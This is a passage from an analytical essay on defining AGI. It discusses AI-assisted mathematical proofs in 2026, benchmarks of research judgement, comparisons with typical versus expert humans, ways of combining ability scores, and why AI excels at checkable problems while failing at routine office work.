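Other people also influenced the timing of OpenAI's attempt. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI as explaining that rumours about two solved prize problems inspired it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August.

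Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained their drafts. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had seen none of the work before its release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI also acknowledged the pair's priority on the Euler equations, a related problem.

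The dispute matters for any definition of AGI based on discovery, because a proof can be new and still rely heavily on unpublished work in the training data. A tester therefore needs to know what the system was trained on. Chollet asks for the same information when measuring how efficiently a system learns.

### The November proofs

Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude tried and failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis as recently as August, but improved a related result. Mathematicians had known that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

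Alpöge announced the full proof on 20 November. He had been preparing for the problem since his student days, and he supplied the plan, which built on Sergei Stepanov's proof of an easier version of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method uses a function that vanishes many times at the same point, a property called multiplicity, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to a setting where they might also work for the real one.

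Claude then did much of the technical mathematics, some of it in an area that Alpöge admits he has not mastered. The argument needed a chain of mathematical constructions, each imitating one unit of multiplicity. Claude proposed using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum over a million numbers would have a thousand links. This suggestion particularly impressed Alpöge. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) gives a similar account of who did what.

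Other people helped check and simplify the result. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the 17 million lines of Lean through four checks, one using an independently written checker, and found no errors. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines, and this version also passed.

Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof than to verify it. Rubinstein's working guide to the proof is 265 pages long, and it still reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright. At an MIT panel in November, Buckmaster said, "For math to be important, it has to have human understanding" (Chu (2026), in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*). If a discovery requires only new knowledge, the Riemann proof can already count as one, since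 mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true. If a discovery must also explain why the hypothesis is true, the proof only partly qualifies so far.

Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them in a November blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, which have almost the same formula. For a two-by-two table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table efficiently, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's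 size.

On 24 November OpenAI released another AI-generated proof, this one about how fast a computer can multiply two large tables of numbers, or matrices. Andreas Maier explains the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For n-by-n matrices, the number of steps grows roughly as n raised to some exponent. The ordinary method has an exponent of 3, and decades of research had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.37. OpenAI's model proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the ordinary method.

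Claude and Alpöge had a known statement to prove, the Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann had written down in 1859. Nobody had told OpenAI's model to aim for an exponent of 9/4, and many researchers had expected it to be 2. Finding an answer that experts did not expect is closer to what people usually mean by discovery, although humans still posed the question.

### Choosing what to work on

Two benchmarks from 2026 test parts of the ability to choose good research, and their results seem to conflict.

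In *TasteVal*, published in October, Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight open-ended research tasks in AI. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempt on each task. AI models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

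*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, came out in August and tests whether a model can pick which of two AI safety research proposals experts consider better. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

These samples are small. A score of 60% means about 55 correct pairs, and random guessing would score at least that well about 4% of the time. Since 60% was the best score among several models, luck may explain much of it. Wang's results make that more likely, and they show no sign of newer models improving at this task.

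The benchmarks support different conclusions partly because only one provides feedback. In *TasteVal*, a model that chooses a poor experiment can see the result and choose a better one next. In *TASTE*, the model has to judge a whole project before anyone has done it, much as a funding committee does.

*TasteVal* and *TASTE* also define success differently. A model can prove the human experts wrong in *TasteVal* by getting a better result with less computing, whereas *TASTE* treats the experts' opinion as the correct answer, so a model would lose a point for spotting a good idea they had missed. That makes a low score harder to interpret, but it probably does not explain scores near 50%. A model with mostly sound judgment should agree with the experts more often than chance unless the experts' choices are themselves close to random, and the human estimate of 77% suggests they are not.

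So the best models appear to be very good at deciding what to try next towards a given goal, and poor at judging which goals deserve the effort. Epoch AI's staff saw a similar weakness when models doing their research tasks struggled to pick out the important findings. Neither benchmark tests the full ability, however. Jaffe and Sherburn supply the research tasks, and Baig, Joren and Benton supply the proposals. A direct test would let a system survey a whole field and choose its own problem, and later ask whether specialists found the answer useful. (The economic value of automating research is a separate matter, which depends on more than the quality of its ideas.)

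### Inventing concepts

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack the ability to invent concepts. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, as in a proof. Induction infers a rule from many examples. Abduction proposes a new explanation. This is the "jump" in the title, Einstein's word for the step from experience to the axioms of a theory.

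Zahavy uses general relativity to argue that better pattern-finding could not replace the jump to new axioms. Einstein had very few observations that Newton's theory could not explain, so induction had little to work with. This challenges the view of some researchers that discovery is a kind of data compression, a search for the shortest program that accounts for the observations. Deduction could not have produced the axioms either, because it starts from them. Zahavy accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the consequences. For the jump itself, he proposes models that can simulate the physical world, which would give an AI something like Einstein's imagined experience of falling or accelerating.

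The Huxiu essay on the 1901 test reaches the same conclusion for different reasons. It predicts that an AI would notice the conflict between Newton and Maxwell and generate many possible solutions, but would keep looking within the old framework. The AI also couldn't recognise which strange idea deserved years of work, and would have no desire of its own to question the theory.

Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump now looks too strong. The paper dates from January, before the wave of mathematical results. Claude had no rule for how long the chain in the Riemann proof should be. It made a guess that gave the argument a new form, and the finished proof confirmed the guess. The essay's last point is also weaker than the others, since an AI could question a theory because someone told it to.

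But the guess was a small step. It came within a plan Alpöge had supplied, and it did not require rethinking what a number is. According to Musser, Goertzel finds that Astra still lacks a creative spark.

Bigger inventions may be hidden in the proofs. Mathematicians often invent concepts while trying to solve somebody else's problem. Évariste Galois developed his theory of groups to find out which equations have solutions of a certain form, and the theory turned out to matter far more than the equations. Until people understand the Riemann proof properly, they can't tell whether it contains an idea of that kind or only a very long combination of known ones.

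There is even less evidence outside mathematics. VentureBeat's list of results from November includes a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity, which sounds much closer to Hassabis's test than a proof does. But a theory of gravity has to match observations as well as be internally consistent. General relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit and predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, which astronomers then measured. The candidate framework has yet to pass a test like that.

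### Whether the proofs are enough

If AGI means a system that can produce new knowledge, the mathematical results satisfy the definition as worded, because they include the exponent of matrix multiplication, which nobody knew before.

The usual reply is that in mathematics, people had already posed a precise question, as Riemann did in 1859. Lean could then distinguish correct proofs from merely plausible ones without relying on anyone's judgment. Such checking makes it practical to run thousands of agents and discard nearly everything they produce, which is one reason AI has succeeded first at tasks whose results can be checked. Hassabis similarly said at MIT that he expected breakthroughs to come first in fields like mathematics, while the physical sciences still have to wait for experiments.

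The part of the reply about problems sets too strict a standard. If solving other people's problems does not count, then very few humans make discoveries, because most scientists spend their careers on questions they inherited from a supervisor or a field. Andrew Wiles did not pose Fermat's Last Theorem, but no one denies that his proof was a discovery.

The part about checking is stronger because it concerns generality. Chemists and historians rarely have a program that can confirm a result overnight, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about how a system would do in those fields, just as AlphaFold's success with proteins was weak evidence about its ability to do anything else. The 2026 systems are much broader than AlphaFold, but their discoveries are concentrated in a few subjects.

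It is therefore reasonable to say that AI meets a discovery standard for solving open problems in mathematics. Calling it AGI on that basis also requires letting one field stand for all the others. There is much less evidence that AI meets a standard that requires choosing its own problems or inventing its own concepts, and the *TASTE* results count against that claim.

### Testing for new concepts

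Hassabis's test is hard to run because the training data would have to exclude everything written after the cut-off, including modern introductions to old books and later corrections to scanned papers. Relativity is so widely known that a small leak could spoil the result.

A cheaper approach is to disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate landmark ideas as puzzles without their field's technical vocabulary, and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. This makes simple recall harder, but a model may still recognise the idea. Gemini 3 Deep Think recognised ARC's colour code from bare numbers, and relativity appears far more often in the training data than ARC does. The person who writes the puzzle also does part of the work of discovery by deciding what the problem is.

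Another problem with a cut-off is that people had written far less by 1911 than they have now. A model trained only on this material might fail to find general relativity because it was bad at physics in general. The testers would therefore first need to show that it could solve ordinary problems of the period. Otherwise, its failure could be due to too little data rather than a lack of imagination.

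The instructions must not give the discovery away. Asking for a theory of gravity compatible with special relativity would point the model towards Einstein's problem. It would be fairer to ask what, if anything, is wrong with current physics. The model should also be able to request experiments, with historians or physicists supplying the results of any that were possible at the time.

The system should also submit only one theory, or a handful in order of preference, and give its reasons. Otherwise, ten thousand agents might produce ten thousand theories, one of which resembled relativity, and a physicist with a modern education might have to pick it out. The physicist would then have made the choice that Einstein had to make. The judges should accept an equivalent theory in different notation, and preferably not know which submissions came from a machine.

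A fair test would also use many historical discoveries from several fields, including some that are not famous, because even a very creative system might miss relativity and find something else. It would need human results for comparison too, but these are impossible to collect because nobody today can forget what physicists have learned since 1911.

A test on the future avoids both that problem and the leaks. Researchers could mix concepts proposed by AI with concepts proposed by people, hide who proposed which, and count how many of each turn out to be useful over the next five or ten years. In mathematics they might not have to wait as long, because a good new concept often shortens existing proofs, and Lean could check the shorter proofs. But a concept can also matter because it raises questions nobody had thought to ask, and shorter proofs would not measure that.

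## Which humans AI is compared with, and how scores are combined

If an AGI has to prove a famous conjecture or invent a scientific concept, nearly every human would fail the test too. Some researchers think that is reason enough to reject such a definition.

### Typical adults or the best humans

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes a common definition of AGI as a machine that can do anything a human can do on a computer. The post argues that because "a human" includes Einstein, the machine has to be a genius, even though the definition sounds like it describes a normal human level. People can then call AGI a human-level milestone and also say it is far off, because AI has not reached a level that almost no human reaches.

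The post's author proposes several terms instead. "Baby AGI" can solve unfamiliar problems at a level well within the human range, though perhaps below average, and the author thinks it clearly exists. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but may lack abilities such as long-term memory. "Strong AGI" can do everything an average person can do on a computer. A machine as good as the best humans would count as superintelligence.

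The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors defended a similar view in the journal Nature in early 2026. In an article for the University of California, Johnson quotes Chen's conclusion that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." No individual can do every mental task, so the four do not require a machine to. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. The second is expert performance, such as a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They hold that the leading language models had reached the first two tiers, and that no one expects the third of a person.

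Many of the philosophers who discussed the article under the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were unconvinced. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and co-authors define general intelligence by comparison with humans, as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, yet dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Another dispute was about learning. The article argues that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true, but under Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

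Chen and the co-authors argue that people judge each other's intelligence by behaviour, so they should judge machines the same way. Tim Maudlin objects that how an answer came about is part of the evidence. In principle, a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, could pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent.

Although language models are not look-up tables, an examiner can still learn much less from a few tests of an AI than from the same tests of a person, because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can solve PhD-level physics problems can almost certainly also plan a holiday. By contrast, one commenter on the LessWrong post found it odd that GPT could analyse differential equations better than most mathematics graduates but couldn't cite a reference correctly. So even someone who accepts the same standard for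 people and machines has good reason to test the machine on more things before deciding that it meets that standard.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes represents the other side of the dispute. Commenters on the post cite his view that AGI depends on the ability to work out unfamiliar tasks, not on how many tasks a system has already mastered. The post's author agrees, but objects that Byrnes wants this ability at the level of a human genius.

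The main argument for such a high level is that exceptional ability is what transforms the world. Another commenter writes that humanity's interesting achievements all come from people who can do what most others can't. The commenter adds that for years before chatbots, people who worried about AGI had in mind a machine with that kind of power. Readers who learned the term from them will be misled if it now refers to something only as capable as an average adult.

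The post's author replies with the good point that "superintelligence" already refers to the more powerful machine. Nick Bostrom used the word as the title of his well-known book on the danger. A very high standard also gives no warning, since people can keep saying "it's not AGI" until the transformation has happened. And because a program can run in many copies at once, one that could learn any job as well as an ordinary employee might transform a good deal without being a genius.

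The typical-human side is more convincing about what the words mean, because ordinary people are the standard example of general intelligence and a definition that excludes them describes something else. But a lower standard helps AI only on tasks where people vary widely. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* lists things that the AI of early 2026 still did worse than almost all humans, including organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, running a vending machine while someone tries to scam you, and learning from experience over more than about a week. On these tasks, that AI fell short whether it was compared with a typical adult or with Einstein.

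### Adults with the relevant skill

Todd doesn't think beating a randomly chosen person is very interesting either, because employers hire people who specialise in the job. The percentiles in "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, likewise refer only to adults who have the skill in question.

The choice between all adults and skilled adults can change a score enormously. Suppose that a share s of adults have some skill, and that all of them do better at it than anyone without it. A system at percentile q among the skilled people then has this percentile among all adults:

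percentile among all adults = (1 − s) + s × q

If 10% of adults play chess and a program is at the 20th percentile of players, it is at the 92nd percentile of adults (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). It would be "Expert" (90th percentile or higher) compared with all adults, but not even "Competent" (50th or higher) compared with people who play.

Comparing AI with skilled people is more informative for individual tasks, but when the tasks are combined, even the modest-sounding "Competent AGI" level excludes all humans. It requires matching the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. That means matching the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounting and so on, and no human comes close to having most of those skills.

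A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests, as a compromise, comparing AI with the median person after a month of training in the task. The post's author accepts a similar comparison, with whatever training is appropriate, and would give the AI the same training. This seems fairer than either alternative, because a machine gets no credit for beating people who have never seen a chessboard, and nobody is expected to know every trade beforehand. It would be expensive, though, because testers would have to train a new group of people for every task.

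Morris and colleagues also place other people's definitions on their scale. They match Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that chatbots were already AGI with "Emerging AGI", and find that several well-known definitions, including Shane Legg's, best fit "Competent AGI". They match OpenAI's charter with "Exceptional AGI", which begins at the 99th percentile. This level is stricter than the charter's wording requires, because a machine could outperform the typical worker in most jobs without outperforming 99 out of 100 workers.

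They are less clear about how many tasks a system must pass. They define a level by performance on "most" tasks and would accept a system that passes the "majority" of a suitable benchmark, but they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage". A system that passed 60% of the tasks would meet the first two descriptions but not the third.

The grid also has only two columns for generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) criticises this and proposes five levels based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. The criticism is fair because, with a threshold of 90%, neither a system that can do 5% of tasks nor one that can do 85% would count as general, and the grid can't record how different they are.

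### Eight tasks out of ten

One of the most demanding tests comes from a bet. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made it in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that AI systems able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Four of the tasks are meant for ordinary adults, two for experts and four for the most capable humans. The list seems to run in that order:

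| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write accurate, engaging obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| Best humans | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; convert mathematicians' proofs into a form a computer can check |

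Someone who could do all six of the easier tasks would still need two from the last row to reach eight, and probably no one has ever done that. Not all of the easier tasks are easy, since the obituaries have to be as good as those in the New York Times.

The test is also lenient because all ten tasks count equally, so AI could win the bet without being able to follow a film or a novel. The rules forbid a completely separate system for each task, but they allow some tailoring, up to about $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work per task.

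By Marcus's count, no system had done more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and possibly none had done any (Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*). Some of the tasks now look much closer to being done. The Riemann proof came in a form a computer can check, but the bet requires an AI to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into such a form. GPT-6 Astra learned ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than the median tester, but those games are much simpler than most commercial games.

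A machine that did eight of the tasks on a list like this would be hard to dismiss as narrow, but failing to do so is weak evidence against general intelligence, because nearly every human would fail too.

### Ten abilities with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, instead adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. It defines AGI as an AI with the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and tests for ten abilities. These are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data showing which mental test scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

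| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tests are easy for people. To test whether an AI stores memories, a user might ask it to recall a shopping list from earlier in the day, or to lay out a document in the format they agreed on that week. GPT-5 scored zero for this ability. It also lost points for inventing facts and for being slow with images and sound.

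The "well-educated adult" in this comparison is unusually well educated. Sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many people with degrees would miss at least two of these. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything in the tests, which is a higher standard than having attended college. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it was 57% as intelligent as an average person or that it beat 57% of people.

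In August 2026, the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still gave official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now far behind the best models. Early in 2026 Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better with a suitable harness, especially on memory, but strongly doubted that it would reach 100%.

A new score would also require deciding whether to count the harness, since agents can now write notes to a file and read them weeks later. Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such workarounds. They call very long prompts and external searches "capability contortions", which use a strength to hide a weakness, and want a system that really stores what it has learned. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, although they admit that a search engine can turn a test of memory into a test of searching. An agent that keeps good notes could therefore score anything from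 zero to nearly full marks for storing memories, depending on which view the tester takes.

### Why an average can mislead

Adding up a person's scores on different mental tests makes some sense, because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call the common factor g, or general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to this work. But the pattern was found in humans and need not hold for AI. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, so its total is a poor guide to how it would do on any particular ability.

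The total is also misleading because most real tasks need several abilities at once. Suppose a job has ten steps, each depending on a different ability, and a system gets each step right 90% of the time. Its average score is 90%, but it completes the job only about 35% of the time (0.9^10). If it always got nine steps right and always failed the tenth, its average would still be 90%, but it would never complete the job.

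Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example. A system with an overall score of 90% but a zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, so they advise publishing all ten scores along with the total. They compare the mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, which is a good comparison but also a reason not to add up the scores at all.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. Reynolds argues that speed and memory should not count the same, because a slow system can still learn and reason over time, but one that keeps no memories can't build on experience. Reynolds would weight abilities by how closely they correlate with general intelligence in humans and how much other abilities depend on them. One illustrative set of weights is 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% for working memory, 12%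 for reading and writing together, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for storing and retrieving memories, and 6% for speed.

With these weights, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to about 64%. The new weights also make the amnesia problem slightly worse, because storing memories now counts for 7% of the score instead of 10%. A system that stored no memories but was perfect at everything else would score 93% instead of 90%. Different weights might help, but in any weighted average a system can make up for a total failure in one ability with high scores in the others.

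Reynolds's second proposal is more useful. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, and a single test would record only the first result. Reynolds would test again after a delay and under changed conditions, check whether the system still knows what testers taught it, and see whether it corrects its own mistakes. One suggested measure correlates the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses before and after. Testers would have to report it alongside the scores, because a system whose scores had all halved would keep the same pattern and be rated perfectly stable.

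If a system is scored by its weakest ability, high scores elsewhere can't make up for amnesia. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and a system reaches a level only if its worst result in each family is good enough. The drawback is that adding a test can lower a score but never raise it, so a system may look worse simply because testers examined it more thoroughly.

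Such a rule is also much stricter than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues describe one landmark as a system that scores above the human median on all ten of their mental faculties. They say such a system can match at least half of the people in the sample, which is true for each faculty separately. But if the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the real figure must be higher. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, it would be one person in 11.

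Requiring the best human level in every faculty would be stricter still, and hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the highest score in the sample because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. The top score among 1,000 volunteers depends heavily on who volunteered.

### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical AI system shows how much these choices matter. Compared with people who have the relevant skill, it is at the 99th percentile in open mathematics, the 90th in writing, the 60th in learning new tasks and the 40th in office work. The weighted rows of the table give office work 70% of the weight, perhaps because it accounts for most wages, and the other three areas 10% each.

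| Rule | Result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median in most areas | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| Above the median in areas with most of the weight | 30% of the weight | No |
| Weighted average percentile above 50 | 52.9 | Yes |
| Above the median in every area | Fails in office work | No |
| Above the 95th percentile in most areas | 1 of 4 | No |

The second and third rules use the same weights but disagree because only the third gives extra credit for scoring far above the median, which lets brilliant mathematics make up for mediocre office work. Averaging percentiles is also questionable, because equal differences in percentile can reflect unequal differences in score. On an IQ-like scale, going from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes about 4 points, but going from the 90th to the 99th takes about 16.

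If the system improved from the 40th percentile to the 51st in office work, it would pass under the second and fourth rules, but if it became better at mathematics than every human who has ever lived, none of the five verdicts would change. Someone who uses one of these rules can therefore be impressed by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and still say, without contradiction, that it brings AGI no closer.

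Each of the three families of definition would put nearly all the weight on one area. The system passes a discovery-based definition even if the bar is the 95th percentile, and a learning-based one if the bar is the median. It fails a work-based definition, at least when compared with people who do office work. If those people make up a third of adults, the formula used for chess puts the same performance at the 80th percentile of all adults, and the system passes by that comparison.

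## Why AI can solve hard problems and still fail at routine work

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations. It gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance and data entry keyers 99%, but mathematicians only 4.7%. Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to estimate the rest from features of each job, such as how much finger dexterity or persuasion it needs. Their *Future of Employment Presentation Slides* list creativity and social intelligence among the expected bottlenecks to automation. Another slide, by Osborne, reads "We find creative jobs to be non-automatable."

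AI researchers expected much the same order. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 of them in 2016. Their median forecast was 8.2 years for AI to match a telephone banking operator (about 2024) and 43.4 years for it to routinely prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals (about 2059). They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, some 28 years before AI could match the best entrants in the Putnam, a student mathematics competition.

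By the end of 2026, AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, while the best public model still failed nearly six in ten of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. These results do not quite refute either forecast, because the journal milestone required AI to think of the theorems as well as prove them, mathematicians still have jobs, and AI may yet take over most bookkeeping. But the forecast order was wrong, and the Putnam forecast was more than 20 years too late, since GPT-6 Astra can already solve nearly all the problems in FrontierMath, which are much harder than the Putnam's.

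In her 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, traces "jagged", the usual word for such uneven ability, to a study that Ethan Mollick co-authored. She gives the example of models that could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

### Moravec's paradox

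In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had spent a very long time improving sight and movement, whereas abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He thought reasoning only seems difficult because people have not yet become good at it.

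Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) compares human abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. The lowlands are arithmetic and rote memorisation, where computers had long since replaced human calculators and record clerks. The foothills are theorem proving and chess, and the peaks are movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. Computers had already reached theorem proving. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks and proved a conjecture by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

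Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives the evolutionary explanation in more detail. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, far too little to specify the brain's connections, which would take something like 100 terabytes. The genome therefore cannot contain finished skills, but evolution could improve how the brain learns them, and the selection pressure to do so was strongest for old skills that mattered to survival. Nearly everyone is good at those skills, so people think of them as easy.

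Erdil concludes that if the best people are far ahead of typical people after the same training, AI will probably master the task early. He therefore expected software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science to be among the next things AI would automate. That was a good forecast for December 2024. The rule is less reliable because, as a commenter objected, Olympic gymnasts are also far ahead of typical people, and gymnastics is the sort of skill that should be hard for machines under the paradox.

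The paradox applies only partly to work at a computer. Using a screen and mouse takes some perception and coordination, and yusu, in *Computer Use*, calls this the "Modern Moravec's Paradox". Toner describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini had to sell merchandise online and reported bugs in the web shop. Nearly all of them were Gemini's own failures to click in the right place. But on OSWorld 2.0, forgotten conditions and unchecked work were bigger problems than clicking. Office work also depends on getting along with people, which Moravec considered among the hardest skills for computers. Evolution did not prepare people for tasks like expense claims, though, and it better explains why robots struggle with laundry than why a model buries the main finding of a report.

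Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts that there is a pattern to explain. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, he argues that nobody has tested whether the pattern exists. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. They focus on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes human difficulty and machine difficulty look like opposites.

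Narayanan thinks it matters more whether a task belongs to a closed domain with fixed rules, such as chess, or an open one, such as law. He also called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, a claim that is hard to defend for mathematics after that autumn's proofs. His distinction has held up better, because a formal proof follows fixed rules as strictly as chess does.

### Checking and retrying

In a closed domain, a computer can usually check the result. Toner credits much of the progress in mathematics and programming to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes whatever led to success more likely. This method requires a reliable signal of success. Narayanan points out that an AI can't write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which ones are good. Feedback is even slower in business strategy, one of Toner's examples, where years may pass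 before anyone knows whether a plan has worked.

A checker is also useful after training, because the system can keep trying. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that finds a proof on 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of finding one in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. A proof checker can then pick out the correct one automatically. If the model writes 500 client reports and only one is good, somebody has to read through them to find it.

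In *On Jaggedness*, Coey describes AI's success on hard problems and failure at routine work as a difference between best-case and worst-case performance. The best case matters when one success is enough, as with a proof. People who judge AI by its best results see fast progress, while those who judge it by its worst see slow progress, because every model so far still makes some basic mistakes.

Failed attempts also have to be harmless. A failed proof wastes computing time, but a payment to the wrong supplier may be hard to get back. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says he finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop online because their errors do less harm. Toner adds that an agent that deals with the public will meet people who try to trick it, whereas a scientist and an AI working on an experiment have the same aim.

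### What nobody tells the AI

The Riemann hypothesis states exactly what a proof must establish, but most requests at work leave out part of the goal. Toner gives an example from home, arranging children's summer camps. Some camps last a day and others a week, some have accreditation, and the children want to go where their friends go. A parent who asks for a schedule may not think to mention that both children need to finish at the same time, and may notice the omission only when the schedule has them finishing at different times.

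Anthropic found similar problems when it let Claude run a small shop for its staff. After getting requests for tungsten cubes, Claude stocked metal objects, but it didn't look up what they cost and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, Claude replied only that it would consider the offer. Few shopkeepers would need a rule for either case. An employer could write such rules, but thinking of them all beforehand is a large part of the work.

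Knowledge of a workplace is even harder to supply. Toner has a colleague whose nearly full-time job is to manage their research centre's finances through Georgetown's online portals. Some of the guidance is out of date, so the colleague has to know whom to ask for an exception, whether that person prefers email or a phone call, and how to stay on good terms with them. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, so nobody can paste it into an AI model the way a programmer can paste in code. An AI system built to do this work at Georgetown would also need rebuilding for the next university.

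Models' lack of unwritten knowledge is a reason to expect them to do worse in a real office than on a benchmark. But it can't explain their low scores on the Remote Labor Index, because the testers supplied everything the projects needed.

### Memory between jobs

An employee who writes the same report every month remembers what the manager changed last time. A model's weights normally stay the same from one job to the next, so an agent can apply those changes only if the harness gives it a record of them.

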